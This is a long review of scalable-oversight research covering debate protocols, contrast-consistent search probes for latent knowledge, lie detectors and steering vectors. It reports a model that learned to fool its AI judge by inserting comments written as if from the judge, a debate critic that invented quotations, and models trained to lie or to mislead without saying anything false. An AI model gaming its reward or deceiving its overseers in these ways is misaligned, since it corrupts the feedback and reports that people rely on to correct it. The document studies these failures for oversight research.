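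### Betting on the flaw instead of finding it

*Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025) gives the most developed answer to this problem by changing Bob's job. Alice, the prover, breaks her claim into smaller ones, and Bob, the estimator, states how likely each combination of them is to be true. Alice then picks one of the smaller claims and says whether Bob's probability for it is too high or too low. If she is right, she gains in proportion to his error, and if she is wrong, she loses. They repeat this with the claim she picked until they reach one that a person can judge.

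In the example of the large number, Bob can say that exactly one of the ten ranges contains a factor and that all ten are equally likely. He therefore gives each of Alice's smaller claims a 90% chance of being true, and the claim that they are all true a 0% chance. Alice doesn't know which range contains the factor either, so she can't reliably tell whether any of his estimates is too high or too low, and she gains almost nothing by continuing. Brown-Cohen and colleagues proved that Bob can always protect himself this way with not much more computing power than Alice has, as long as each claim splits into only a few parts.

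The protocol makes it harder for honest provers to win, because Bob can also defeat a sound argument by doubting many of its parts. An honest Alice is sure to win only if she can answer every smaller claim that comes up and her argument is stable. An argument is stable if, when each smaller claim has at most a chance ε of being wrong, the conclusion has at most a chance ρ × ε of being wrong, where ρ is a fairly small number.

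If two-thirds of the studies of a drug find that it works, a sixth of all the studies, or a quarter of the favourable ones, would have to be wrong to overturn the claim that most find it works. An error rate of 1/4 can therefore reverse the conclusion with certainty, so ρ is 4. If an argument needs all ten of its parts to be true, ρ is 10, because errors of 10% in each part can make it wrong every time if they never coincide. The theorem guarantees an honest prover an average reward of 1/ρ^(*d*+1) when the argument has *d* levels. With three levels, that is 1/256 for the drug studies and 1/10,000 for the ten-part argument, which gives a model very little to learn from.

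The protocol therefore rejects some correct arguments to be safe, including many long proofs in which every step has to hold. An earlier version of the paper defined stability in a way that made the main theorem wrong, and three of the paper's six authors found and corrected the mistake.

In *When Debate Fails*, Guan and Hou (2026) tried to train language models to play this game. Bob's estimates didn't steadily improve, and Alice's behaviour barely changed. Guan and Hou attribute this to a mismatch between the incentives in the theory and what reinforcement learning can teach, and say that their result doesn't refute the theory. Even that diagnosis goes somewhat beyond the evidence. The models were small (one to eight billion parameters), and Alice often broke a claim into parts that had little to do with it, so the experiment never got far enough to test obscure arguments.

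### Why a hidden passage helped

Tests with human judges began badly. Parrish and colleagues (2022) used QuALITY, a set of hard multiple-choice questions about passages often several thousand words long. People wrote debates of one or two turns about the answers, and others, acting as judges, read the debates and chose an answer. The debates did not make the judges significantly more accurate.

Michael and colleagues (2023) returned to QuALITY in *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* with longer exchanges and a more useful baseline called consultancy, in which a single adviser argues for one answer and the judge can ask questions. The adviser has to defend the wrong answer half the time, so a judge who always believed the adviser would be right 50% of the time. Khan and colleagues (2024) replaced the human debaters with language models in *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to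 More Truthful Answers*. A Google DeepMind team led by Zachary Kenton (2024) then tried a wider range of tasks in *On Scalable Oversight with Weak LLMs Judging Strong LLMs*.

| Experiment | Task | Judges | What the judges lacked | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Parrish (2022) | Questions about long passages | People | Full access to the passage | No significant improvement |
| Michael (2023) | Questions about long passages | People | The passage | 84% correct with debate, 74% with consultancy |
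| Khan (2024) | Questions about long passages | People and weaker models | The passage | People 88% correct with debate and 60% without; models 76% and 48% |
| Kenton (2024) | Mathematics, code, logic and images, among others | Weaker models | On these tasks, only ability | Better than consultancy by a smaller margin; not reliably better than answering alone |

According to *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026), judges were less accurate under consultancy than under debate in all of the last three studies. Human judges made many of their mistakes because the adviser had obscured the relevant evidence, which an opponent in a debate can point out.

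This explains much of the variation. When only the debaters can see the passage, each can give the judge new information by quoting what the other would rather leave out. If the judge already has the whole question and all the evidence, the debaters can help only by reasoning better. The second situation matters more for debate's original purpose, because a person overseeing a very capable AI may have every document and still not understand it. No system in 2018 was generally smarter than its judge, so Irving and colleagues had recommended hiding information from the judge as a practical substitute for superior intelligence. This made it possible to test debate, but it also made the test easier to pass.

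The baseline also made debate look more effective than it was. Real models don't usually argue for answers they believe are wrong, so an adviser who must do so half the time is unusually misleading. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) removed both advantages. A strong model wrote its own solution to a programming problem or a visual logic puzzle, and a weaker model had to say whether it was correct. In consultancy, the strong model then defended its solution. In debate, a critic could also agree or disagree with the solution.

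Debate improved the judge's score by 7 to 16 percentage points in three of five pairs of models and had no effect in the other two. In the three successful pairs, the critic was clearly better than the judge at recognising wrong solutions, and the judge checked the critic's objections. In the other two, the critic was no better, and the judge tended to summarise the objections without checking them. An update, *When does debate help a weak judge?* (2026), added mathematics problems and described the condition for debate to help as a minimum level of ability in the judge. Five pairs are too few to separate these explanations.

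Almost all of the benefit came from the critic's first statement. Further rebuttals made no measurable difference, although in theory a weak judge gets its power from the long exchange. These tasks may have been short enough for a single objection to settle them.

Debate did improve people's judgments in one recent experiment that used no hidden text. In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) recruited 507 people for several experiments on unfamiliar technologies, and arranged for about half of the judges to start with a false belief about the topic. Two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 then debated a more specific question. The share of judges who chose the right answer rose from 41.3% to 57.6%. With a single adviser, it fell from 51.3% to 48.8%.

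The debate group began about ten points lower, so its final lead of nine points is a fairer measure than its gain of sixteen. Even so, 57.6% is a poor result when there are only two answers. Carro and colleagues also say that the benefit carried over to related questions, but that improvement, from 50.6% to 58.4%, was not statistically significant. Debate had mixed results when models were the judges. GPT-5.2's score rose from 84.9% to 90.4%, while Claude Sonnet 4's fell from 85.3% to 79.0%, a drop that could be due to chance.

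### Training with debate

In 2025, the UK AI Security Institute set out how debate might support a safety case, a structured argument that a particular system is safe enough to use. In this sketch, Buhl and colleagues argue that training through debate could make an AI research agent honest enough not to sabotage its company's work. Elasky and colleagues explain that the argument needs debate to provide a trustworthy reward. It also assumes that training settles on good play, that the model explores enough of the possible strategies, and that obscure arguments don't defeat the honest side. The sketch contains no experiment, so in 2025 even the first of these conditions was largely untested.

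Google DeepMind tested part of it in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (Kenton, Janzer and colleagues, 2026), which trained a model on competition-style mathematics problems with a weaker model as the judge. In RLAIF, or reinforcement learning from AI feedback, a model does the job of the human raters in RLHF. In the ordinary version, the judge read each solution and voted eight times on whether it was correct, and the share of favourable votes was the reward. In the debate version, a second copy of the model wrote a criticism before the judge voted. If six of the eight votes then favoured the solution, its writer received a reward of 0.75 and the critic 0.25.

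Without a critic, the model learned to fool the judge by inserting comments written as if they came from the judge. By 60% of the way through training, it did this in almost every solution. Its rewards kept rising while its accuracy fell. With a critic, accuracy rose more slowly but then stayed near its peak. The difference matters outside mathematics, where developers often can't measure accuracy and so don't know when to stop training.

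At the peak, debate improved the model's score only slightly, from 72.6% to 74.7%. The model reached 77.3% when its reward was based on the correct answers, so debate recovered about 45% of the loss from using the weak judge.

The critic did not debate honestly either. In early runs it won nearly every time by writing at great length, so the team limited it to 150 words. Even then it used bold type and capital letters, and against a weakened judge it invented quotations. Kenton and colleagues think models will fool the judge unless the rules restrain them. They mention a similar experiment by Wells and colleagues (2026), in which solutions became more accurate while the critic learned to win with false objections.

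In a post about the DeepMind work, Brown-Cohen and Kenton argue that a lying critic is acceptable because developers keep only the model that writes the first answer. A relentless critic forces that model to produce solutions that survive attack. This is reasonable for mathematics, where the easiest way to survive is to be right. On questions without a clear answer, it might be easier to write whatever a hostile critic can't make look bad. Accepting a lying critic also falls short of the expectation in the 2018 paper that both sides would tell the truth.

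### A slow programme with long gaps

Debate fits a hype cycle less well than RLHF does. It had a striking first result, and researchers later tested its claims against simpler methods. But there is little sign of a rush of papers and people after 2018, and the original paper has a long section on ways the idea could fail. The most damaging early criticism came in 2020 from a team that included one of debate's inventors. Optimism outlasted the evidence to some extent. OpenAI still included debate in its August 2022 plans for helping people judge AI, although there was no known remedy for obscure arguments.

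The gaps had practical causes too. The inventors wanted debates in ordinary language, but no model could hold one, so researchers first tested debates about pixels and then debates between people. Models good enough to debate long passages were available by 2024, and DeepMind's experiment needed reinforcement learning on a model that could still improve at the task. The null result of 2022 came from short debates between people with no training in the game, so it was weak evidence about the original proposal.

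Some of the same people, including Irving, have worked on debate throughout. He continued at the UK AI Security Institute and is now chief scientist of Resolution, which 80,000 Hours describes as a new organisation for research on aligning superintelligence. New theory is also still appearing. *Debate is efficient with your time* (2026) analyses how much human oversight a debate requires, according to Carro and colleagues. Brown-Cohen and Kenton plan to try debate next on tasks without clear right answers. They suggest treating a stronger model's judgments as the correct answers, which would make the results only as reliable as those judgments.

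## Contrast-consistent search: unsupervised probes for what a model knows

In debate, a person judges what AI systems say. Another approach is to look inside a system for information that it has but doesn't report. *Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021) named the problem of getting a system to report such information, and explained it with an AI that guards a diamond. The AI predicts what a camera in the vault will show after each possible plan, and carries out a plan whose predicted footage looks good to people. But some plans might replace the diamond with a fake or tamper with the camera, and the footage would look equally good. To predict that footage correctly, the AI must represent the swap or the tampering somewhere in its calculations.

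The obvious approach is to train the AI to answer questions about easy cases, where people know what happened, but this may not keep it honest in hard ones. Two different strategies would do equally well in this training. A "direct translator" reports what the AI has worked out, while a "human simulator" predicts what a person watching the video would believe. They give different answers only when the person is fooled. If the people who supply the training answers make mistakes, training will favour the simulator, because it reproduces those mistakes.

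A year later, *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision* (Burns, Ye and colleagues, 2022) introduced contrast-consistent search (CCS), which does not use human answers. Christiano, Cotra and Xu had wanted a solution that would work even in the worst case, but CCS was an attempt to make progress with existing models.

### How the search works

The method starts with yes-or-no questions, which researchers write out with both answers, such as "Are cats mammals? Yes" and "Are cats mammals? No". One text in this contrast pair is true and the other false, but researchers don't have to label which is which. They then run the model on both texts and record its activation at the last token of each.

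The two activations differ most obviously because one text ends in "Yes" and the other in "No". To remove this difference, the researchers subtract the average activation of all the "Yes" texts from each "Yes" text's activation, and do the same for the "No" texts. Suppose one entry of the activation averages 5 over the "Yes" texts and 1 over the "No" texts. If the two texts about cats have values of 6 and 0, this normalisation turns them into 1 and −1. Ideally, the remaining difference reflects which text is true.

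A linear probe then converts each normalised activation into a number *p* between 0 and 1, intended as the probability that the text is true. If x⁺ is the "Yes" text and x⁻ the "No" text, training looks for the weights that make this loss smallest on average:

[p(x⁺) − (1 − p(x⁻))]² + min(p(x⁺), p(x⁻))²

The consistency term on the left is zero when the two probabilities add up to 1, as they should for a statement and its negation. The confidence term on the right is small when at least one probability is close to 0. Without the confidence term, a probe could get a perfect score by assigning 0.5 to every statement.

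| p(x⁺) | p(x⁻) | Consistency term | Confidence term | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.2 | 0.01 | 0.04 | 0.05 |
| 0.2 | 0.9 | 0.01 | 0.04 | 0.05 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.04 | 0.16 | 0.20 |
| 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |

To answer a question, the method averages p(x⁺) and 1 − p(x⁻). If p(x⁺) is 0.9 and p(x⁻) is 0.2, the average is 0.85, so the answer is yes. But swapping the two probabilities gives the opposite answer with the same loss, so the loss can't be used to tell a probe for truth from a probe for falsehood. Burns and colleagues chose whichever reading was more accurate on the test questions, which uses a little information from the labels and means that no probe can score below 50%. They also outlined a way to decide without labels, using statements joined with "and", an idea that Bashkansky and colleagues (2023) took up in *Surely You're Lying, Mr. Model*.

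### A gain of four points

Burns and colleagues tested CCS on six language models and ten datasets, including film and product reviews, news topics, story endings and common sense questions. Their main baseline was zero-shot prompting, which gives the model a question without worked examples and takes the answer it rates more probable. After a correction for models that favour one answer, this baseline was right 67.2% of the time. CCS was right 71.2% of the time, and a linear probe trained with labels 83.7%, so CCS closed about a quarter of the gap between the baseline and the labelled probe. These averages exclude one model that had been trained on nine of the ten datasets. For one of the other five models, CCS did about two points worse than the baseline.

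Two other results did more to raise hopes for the method. First, when the prompt began with a series of wrong answers, the accuracy of a model called UnifiedQA fell from 80.4% to 70.9%, while CCS on the same model rose from 82.1% to 83.8%. This suggested that a model's activations could contain the right answer even when its output was wrong. However, the wrong answers didn't mislead most of the models, and Burns and colleagues found that a series of correct answers had a similar effect, so the unusual format may have caused the drop. Second, probes often worked on tasks they hadn't been trained on. Those trained only on Amazon reviews averaged 71.8% across the datasets.

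Burns regarded CCS as a prototype for one part of a larger plan. Human labels become unreliable once a model knows more than people do, but a method that never used them needn't change. A superhuman model might represent both what a person would say and what the model itself takes to be true. Burns expected it to have only a few such truth-like features, so researchers could find them all and work out which was which. For instance, on a question that no human can answer, the feature for human opinion should stay near 50%, while the feature for the model's own view should give a confident answer. Burns said the experiments hadn't shown that CCS could tell these features apart or catch a model that was actively deceiving people.

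### Hopes for a lie detector

Readers had some reason to see this work as a lie detector. Burns and colleagues gave the example of an AI trained to play Diplomacy, a board game in which players gain by lying. Its messages might be false while its activations still represented the truth, and CCS might expose the lie. They hadn't tested this because they knew of no suitable experiment, but they suggested it as a stress test for later work.

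Some people thought from the start that the excitement was excessive. Huben (2022) wrote *My Reservations about Discovering Latent Knowledge* in the month the paper appeared, partly for "proper calibration of hype", and thought a gain of four points was too small. The following March, Roger (2023) called the research direction promising in *What Discovering Latent Knowledge Did and Did Not Find*, but thought that people had often "got a bit carried away". By the end of 2023, the editor of one alignment forum knew of dozens of people who had wanted to start work in this direction, and a team at Google DeepMind had spent a long time trying to turn CCS into a detector for deception.

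### What the loss contributes

Burns and colleagues argued that CCS works because truth satisfies logical consistency conditions that few other features in a model are likely to satisfy. Their own results gave a reason to doubt this explanation. They had also tried principal component analysis (PCA), which finds the direction along which data vary most. They subtracted the "No" activation from the "Yes" activation in each pair, applied PCA to the differences, and split the questions by which side of zero they fell on along that direction. This method uses no rule about negation, yet it was right 70.1% of the time, only 1.1 points less than CCS.

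Scott Emmons drew attention to this comparison in May 2023 and argued that the contrast pairs were responsible for almost all of the performance. A short calculation helps to explain why. For any direction, let *a* and *b* be the scores of the two normalised texts in a pair. Both average zero over the dataset, so:

variance of (*a* − *b*) = average of *a*² + average of *b*² − 2 × average of *ab*

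The squares are large when the scores are extreme, and the last term raises the total when *a* and *b* have opposite signs. PCA selects for high variance, so it already favours confident and opposite answers. Schouten and Bloem (2025) rewrote CCS as an eigenproblem, the kind of calculation used for PCA, and obtained similar performance without gradual training.

Emmons's point counts against the explanation of CCS, but not against its accuracy. *Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery* (Farquhar, Varma and colleagues at DeepMind, 2023) goes further and proves that the loss doesn't single out truth. Take any yes-or-no property of a question, such as whether it has an even number of words. Let a probe give 1 to the "Yes" text and 0 to the "No" text when the question has this property, and 0 and 1 when it doesn't. For a question with an even number of words, the loss is [1 − (1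 − 0)]² + min(1, 0)² = 0, and for one with an odd number it is also 0. The probe therefore reaches the lowest possible loss, although it only tracks whether the word count is even.

A second theorem shows that researchers could change any probe to give any pattern of answers without changing its loss. To reverse an answer, they replace each probability *p* in the pair with 1 − *p*. For example, 0.9 and 0.2 become 0.1 and 0.8, and both pairs have sums that differ from 1 by 0.1. The proof uses a corrected loss because the original slightly favours low probabilities without justification.

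The two theorems refute the argument that CCS must find truth because truth is consistent, but neither shows that CCS will go wrong in practice. A linear probe can use only what the model represents in a suitable form, and a model may not represent whether a question has an even number of words. Only experiments can show whether CCS finds truth, because that depends on which features are prominent in the activations.

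### Bananas, sheds and Alice

Farquhar and colleagues randomly added the word "Banana" to half of a set of film reviews that CCS could sort into positive and negative, and "Shed" to the other half. With Chinchilla, a DeepMind model with 70 billion parameters, the unsupervised methods then did no better than chance at sorting the reviews. PCA mostly separated reviews by the added word instead, and so did many of the CCS probes, some of them perfectly. Both texts in a pair contained the same added word, so a probe could not succeed just by detecting it. The probe had to respond to the combination of word and label, for example by scoring "positive" high after "Banana" and low after "Shed".

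Nobody would add such words to a real dataset, so Farquhar and colleagues tried something more natural. They inserted a sentence giving a character called Alice a randomly chosen opinion of the review. The methods then predicted Alice's opinion rather than the review's tone. For a model trained to follow instructions, the effect was as clear only when the prompt repeated the opinion emphatically. They cautioned that the probes might not represent Alice's beliefs, since they could have learned merely to check whether the word "positive" or "negative" appeared twice.

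In a subtler version, the prompt showed Alice sorting texts by topic and always giving wrong answers about companies because she dislikes capitalism, but it didn't include her opinion on the text in question. Nearly half of the CCS probes, which differed only in their random starting weights, then gave the wrong answer Alice would give for new texts about companies, while remaining accurate on other topics. PCA mostly continued to give correct answers, so this experiment is weaker evidence against unsupervised methods in general.

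The team also compared three ordinary prompts for TruthfulQA, a set of questions about common misconceptions. An instruction to interpret each question literally made the methods noticeably more accurate on Chinchilla. That instruction shouldn't have mattered if the methods had found what the model knew. Without the correct answers, a researcher also can't tell which wording to trust.

A probe trained with labels worked well throughout these experiments, so the activations still contained the correct answers, but CCS had found a more prominent feature instead. When the paper appeared, five members of the team were more than 95% confident that CCS would not directly help anyone carry out an alignment strategy. They were about 70% confident that the same was true of the wider family of unsupervised consistency methods.

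### How many truth-like features there are

Burns's plan required a list of candidates short enough to check. Roger looked for more candidates by running CCS repeatedly, each time requiring the new probe's direction to be perpendicular to all the earlier ones so that it could not reuse their information. Even after 20 rounds, accuracy fell only slightly on most datasets. In UnifiedQA, removing the first direction lowered the accuracy of a probe trained on all the datasets from 92% to 91%.

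Roger also found that untrained probes with random weights were right 75% of the time on some easy datasets, helped by the rule that reverses a probe's answers when its accuracy is below 50%. On new questions, trained probes sometimes had a loss above 0.2, the value in the table for answering 0.4 every time. A probe could therefore choose the right answer more often than not while assigning probabilities that made little sense as beliefs.

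One of the experiments supported CCS by showing that a single probe trained on all the datasets was about as accurate as separate probes, so the method wasn't just exploiting a different accident in each dataset. Burns replied that an improvement from 75% to 95% removes four-fifths of the errors, and that nobody had claimed to have found a unique direction. If the 20 directions divided statements into true and false in nearly the same way, they would count as one for practical purposes. That is a fair answer for ordinary questions, but the plan depended on unusual ones, where human opinion and the truth differ, and the 20 probes might disagree on those.

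Farquhar and colleagues had another reason to doubt that the list would be short. Representing what different political groups, cultures and famous people believe helps a language model predict text from the internet, and each set of beliefs can be as consistent as the truth. The team tried to show CCS recovering the mistaken beliefs of political groups but got no clear result, so their case here rests on argument.

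### Probes with labels

In *Still No Lie Detector for Language Models*, Levinstein and Herrmann (2023) examined both CCS and Azaria and Mitchell's probe, which was trained with labels. In tests on LLaMA 30B, summarised in *Still no lie detector for LLMs*, both failed to generalise in very basic ways. *Truth is Universal*, a later paper on lie detection, reports that classifiers trained on affirmative statements didn't work on statements containing "not". Because both probes failed, Levinstein and Herrmann's criticism applies to ready-made lie detectors in general, not just unsupervised ones. They don't claim that language models have no beliefs, and they thought recent arguments for that view were mistaken.

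Probes trained on labelled data have since improved. The classifier in *Truth is Universal* separated simple true statements from false ones with 94% accuracy and detected more complicated lies with 95% accuracy. *Eliciting Latent Knowledge from Quirky Language Models* (2023) describes models trained to make systematic errors. Simple probes could still recover the correct answers from these models, including on harder problems than those used to train the probes. This supports the premise of CCS that a model can represent an answer it doesn't give.

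The results are less encouraging for models trained to lie. *Did You Lie* trained 13 reasoning models to lie and compared them with models that were only prompted to lie. On prompted lies, detectors worked better with more capable models, but every activation-based detector did much worse on the trained liars. The paper concludes that current detectors can't support confident claims about when a model is lying.

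Even a probe that detected every false statement would miss some deception. Berger (2026), in *Probing the Limits of the Lie Detector Approach to LLM Deception*, tested three open models and found that some could reliably mislead people without saying anything false. Labelled probes also bring back the diamond problem, because someone has to know the correct answers before training.

### Unsupervised elicitation after CCS

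Researchers have continued to repair CCS. *Cluster-norm for Unsupervised Probing of Knowledge* (Laurito et al., 2024) sorts the contrast pairs into groups with similar activations and normalises each group separately. If the texts with "Banana" form one group and those with "Shed" another, normalising them separately removes much of the difference between the groups. More recently, Sadiekh, Ericheva and Agarwal adapted CCS to compare harmful and safe statements in 16 models.

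*Ground-Truth Label Imbalance Impairs the Performance of Contrast-Consistent Search* reports that CCS can also fail when the training data has more questions with one answer than the other. Burns and colleagues had used equal numbers of each. Balancing the answers is hard without knowing them, so this limits a method meant to work without labels.

Wen and colleagues (2025) pursued the same aim in *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models*, but their algorithm searches over labels instead of activations. It looks for a set of true-or-false labels that are logically consistent and that the model finds easy to predict from one another, then trains the model on them. They used it to build an assistant from Claude 4 Sonnet without human labels. On average, the assistant scored about as well as a version trained on the human labels that Anthropic used in production. It did better in chat and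 safety but worse in mathematics and code. They described the work of Burns and colleagues as a "simple toy" setting by comparison. The assistant is a much stronger practical result than a four-point gain, but people could also label the tasks it was tested on, so it doesn't show that the method would work where they can't.

Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues, including Roger, tested this in *Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation* (2026). They compared CCS, PCA, several kinds of prompting, and probes trained with labels on an easy task (judging statements about which of two numbers is larger). These probes are a version of the approach that Christiano, Cotra and Xu had considered first. The team replaced the algorithm used for the Claude assistant with one that needs less compute and that earlier work had found about as accurate.

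The experiments used Llama 3.1 models that had not been trained as assistants. In one, the methods had to judge whether political statements were factually correct, but most sorted the statements by political leaning instead. In another, they had to recognise malicious computer commands after training on data in which 99% or 100% of the examples were safe. A third mixed mathematics problems with political opinions, and a good method should have been unsure about the opinions. No method did reliably well on any of the three. Combining several unsupervised predictors, or adding labels from the easy task, helped only partly.

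CCS now has a small role, but its contrast pairs have lasted better than its loss function. Farquhar and colleagues ended their criticism by saying that activations from contrast pairs "may still serve as a useful interpretability tool". Researchers who build steering vectors also subtract the activations for one side of a contrast pair from those for the other.

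## Steering vectors: from striking demonstrations to reliability tests

Researchers can make a steering vector from the same kind of contrasting text pairs that CCS used to read a model's activations, and use it to change what a model writes. The vector takes minutes to make, doesn't alter the model's weights, and stops having an effect as soon as researchers stop adding it to the activations.

### Making a vector and choosing its strength

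To make a model more cheerful, researchers write cheerful prompts and gloomy partners for them, run the model on both, and record the activations at one layer. The vector is the difference between the averages:

**v** = (average activation on cheerful prompts) − (average activation on gloomy prompts)

When the model then processes a new prompt, they replace the activation **h** at that layer with

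**h′** = **h** + α**v**

The number α sets the strength, and a negative α pushes towards gloom.

Suppose activations have only two entries. Two cheerful prompts give (4, 1) and (2, 3), and the matching gloomy prompts give (1, 2) and (1, 0). The averages are (3, 2) and (1, 1), and their difference is **v** = (2, 1). Suppose also that the later layers produce cheerful text whenever the first entry is above 1.5. A new prompt has the activation (0, 2).

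| α | **h′** | Resulting text | Length of **h′** |
|---|---|---|---|
| −1 | (−2, 1) | Gloomy | 2.2 |
| 0 | (0, 2) | Gloomy | 2.0 |
| 0.5 | (1, 2.5) | Gloomy | 2.7 |
| 1 | (2, 3) | Cheerful | 3.6 |
| 5 | (10, 7) | Probably broken | 12.2 |

A small push has no visible effect, and a very large one produces an activation about three times as long as any of the four used to compute the vector. Later layers have never processed anything like it, and real models often repeat a word when this happens. The right strength also depends on the prompt. If the new activation had been (−3, 1), an α of 1 would have moved it only to (−1, 2), and the text would have stayed gloomy.

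### Love, weddings and honesty

The first demonstrations needed very little data. In *Steering Language Models With Activation Engineering*, Turner, Thiergart and colleagues (2023) made a vector from two prompts, "Love" and "Hate", and used it to steer GPT-2-XL, an OpenAI model from 2019. Asked to continue "I hate you because", the unsteered model wrote an insult. With the vector, it wrote "you are so beautiful and I want to be with you forever". A vector for weddings, added at the best layer, put wedding-related words into more than 90% of the model's texts, up from about 2%. For most other topics, the gain was only between 5% and 20%.

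Turner and colleagues hoped to close what they called an "elicitation overhang", meaning abilities that a model has but nobody knows how to bring out. A model that has learned to imitate eloquent poets and awkward mathematicians might be able to write eloquent mathematics, yet no prompt would produce it because the training data contained no eloquent mathematics. Adding a vector might activate both abilities at once. When the team first announced the technique, they also suspected that adding vectors could adjust the goals a network pursues. Steering output toward love and weddings was weak evidence for that, since a model can change topic without changing goals.

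A 2024 revision of the paper added tests on toxic text. Steering lowered the average toxicity score of OPT, an older model from Meta, from 0.134 to 0.112, but made its writing less fluent. On the newer Llama 3, the score fell only from 0.114 to 0.108. Prompting did badly on OPT, with a score of 0.200, but OPT had not been trained to follow instructions. Prompting became a much harder baseline to beat with later models that had this training.

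A vector from a single pair of prompts also contains every accidental difference between them. Panickssery, Gabrieli and colleagues (2023), in *Steering Llama 2 via Contrastive Activation Addition*, reduced this noise by averaging over hundreds of pairs. Each pair repeated one multiple-choice question and differed only in the final letter, A or B, where one letter stood for the behaviour of interest and the other for its opposite. They tested seven behaviours relevant to alignment, including corrigibility, a model's willingness to let people change it. In the 13-billion-parameter version of Llama 2 Chat, the average probability of the corrigible answer rose from 0.57 to 0.83 with the vector added and fell to 0.45 with it subtracted. An instruction in the system prompt raised it to 0.79, and using both raised it to 0.93.

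The sycophancy vector did worse on the same test. Adding it to the 13-billion-parameter model should have made sycophantic answers more likely, but their probability fell slightly, from 0.63 to 0.60. With only 50 test questions per behaviour, a difference that small means little, but it hardly shows that the vector controls sycophancy. In the discussion under *Steering Llama 2 with contrastive activation additions*, a commenter also doubted that an earlier reduction in sycophancy went beyond what finetuning, or further training, could have achieved. In the paper's own comparison, steering added to the effect of finetuning for three of the seven behaviours.

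Zou, Phan and colleagues (2023) expressed the broadest hopes in *Representation Engineering*. They proposed studying whole patterns of activation instead of single neurons and their connections, and compared this to a similar shift in neuroscience. To find a direction for a concept such as honesty, they ran a model on texts that varied in honesty, asked it to consider how much each contained, and fitted a linear model to the activations. They then used these directions to monitor and control models. Mechanistic interpretability researchers aimed to understand networks well enough to make them safer, and Zou, Phan and colleagues concluded that "many aspects of this goal can be addressed today". Their applications included lying, power-seeking and jailbreaks. Their methods also raised accuracy on TruthfulQA, a test of common misconceptions, by 18.1 percentage points over asking the model directly.

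### What the averages hid

All three papers mainly reported average effects. In *Analysing the Generalisation and Reliability of Steering Vectors*, Tan, Chanin and colleagues (2024) used Panickssery's method on 40 datasets and two chat models. For each question, they measured how much higher the model scored the answer showing the behaviour than the alternative, with the vector applied at seven strengths from −1.5 to 1.5. They then fitted a line through the results and called its slope the steerability. A negative slope means the vector pushes the model away from the behaviour it is meant to encourage.

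For several datasets, almost half of the questions had negative slopes. An average can hide this. If half the questions have a slope of 3 and the other half a slope of −1, the average is 1 and the vector appears to work. A negative slope may not change the model's answer, because the preferred option may stay ahead, but a developer who relies on the vector for safety would make some cases worse.

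Part of the variation came from the format of the questions. Tan and colleagues had balanced the data so that the answer showing the behaviour was A as often as B, but the model was still easier to steer towards B in the corrigibility dataset and towards A in one about self-awareness. Balancing removes a preference for one letter from the vector, but evidently the model's response to the vector can still favour one. Much of the variation in other datasets remained unexplained.

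Vectors often kept working when the researchers added new instructions to the prompt, though less well on average. They transferred better between prompts that already produced similar behaviour without steering. This is a problem for safety work, which usually aims to produce behaviour the model doesn't normally show. The two models tended to be steerable on the same datasets, so steerability depended more on the behaviour than on the model.

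Braun, Eickhoff and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding (Un)Reliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models*, found a partial explanation. They built vectors from seven types of prompt. All seven worked on average but often had the opposite of the desired effect on individual inputs. Steering worked better when the activation differences from separate pairs of prompts pointed in similar directions. In the two-dimensional example, the first pair differs by (3, −1) and the second by (1, 3). Multiplying these entry by entry and adding gives 3 − 3 = 0, so the differences are at right angles, and their average, (2, 1), describes neither pair well. Researchers can check how closely the differences align before steering. Steering also worked better when the activations for the two sides formed clearly separate groups, which the follow-up *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language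 Models* (2026) confirmed.

Related techniques were unreliable on models other than those they were first tested on. In *Steering off Course*, Da Silva, Sethuraman and colleagues (2025) tested three of them on up to 36 models from 14 families. One, called DoLa, tries to make answers more factual by comparing the predictions of a model's last layer with those of an earlier layer. On one TruthfulQA measure, it raised the original Llama's score from 0.26 to 0.32, but it left most newer models' scores unchanged and lowered the largest Qwen 2 model's score from 0.44 to 0.39. The other two techniques compress worked examples of a task into a vector, and their success also varied widely. These failures are only indirect evidence about steering vectors, because none of the three techniques uses contrasting prompts in the way Panickssery and colleagues did, but they show that a result on one family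 of models may not hold for others.

### AxBench and the strength of a good prompt

In January 2025, Wu and colleagues published AxBench, which tested steering against the obvious alternative of asking the model to do what one wants. A model had to follow an ordinary instruction while working a given concept into its answer. A second model rated the answer from 0 to 2 for including the concept, following the instruction and writing fluently. The final score is the harmonic mean of the three ratings:

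score = 3 / (1/*concept* + 1/*instruction* + 1/*fluency*)

Ratings of 2, 2 and 1 give a score of 1.5, but a zero on any of the three makes the score zero. So a vector that fills an answer with wedding talk scores zero if the answer no longer makes sense.

The scores below are for the 9-billion-parameter version of Google's Gemma 2. The last two rows come from a reply, *SAEs Are Good for Steering* (Arad, Mueller and Belinkov, 2025). Prompting has two scores because each layer has its own set of concepts.

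| Method | What it does | Layer 20 | Layer 31 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompting | Tells the model to include the concept | 1.075 | 1.072 |
| LoReFT | Trains a small edit to the activations | 0.777 | 0.764 |
| LoRA | Finetunes a small set of added weights | 0.602 | 0.580 |
| ReFT-r1 | Learns one direction from examples | 0.630 | 0.401 |
| Difference in means | Adds an ordinary steering vector | 0.322 | 0.158 |
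| SAE | Turns up one latent | 0.191 | 0.140 |
| SAE, rerun in the reply | Turns up one latent | 0.293 | 0.387 |
| SAE, selected latents | Turns up one latent that passes a test | 0.546 | 0.470 |

AxBench became known for the poor result of SAEs, whose latents each supply a direction that can be added to a model's activations. But ordinary steering vectors also scored less than a third as high as prompting, so neither method was a sensible choice for putting a topic into a chatbot's answers.

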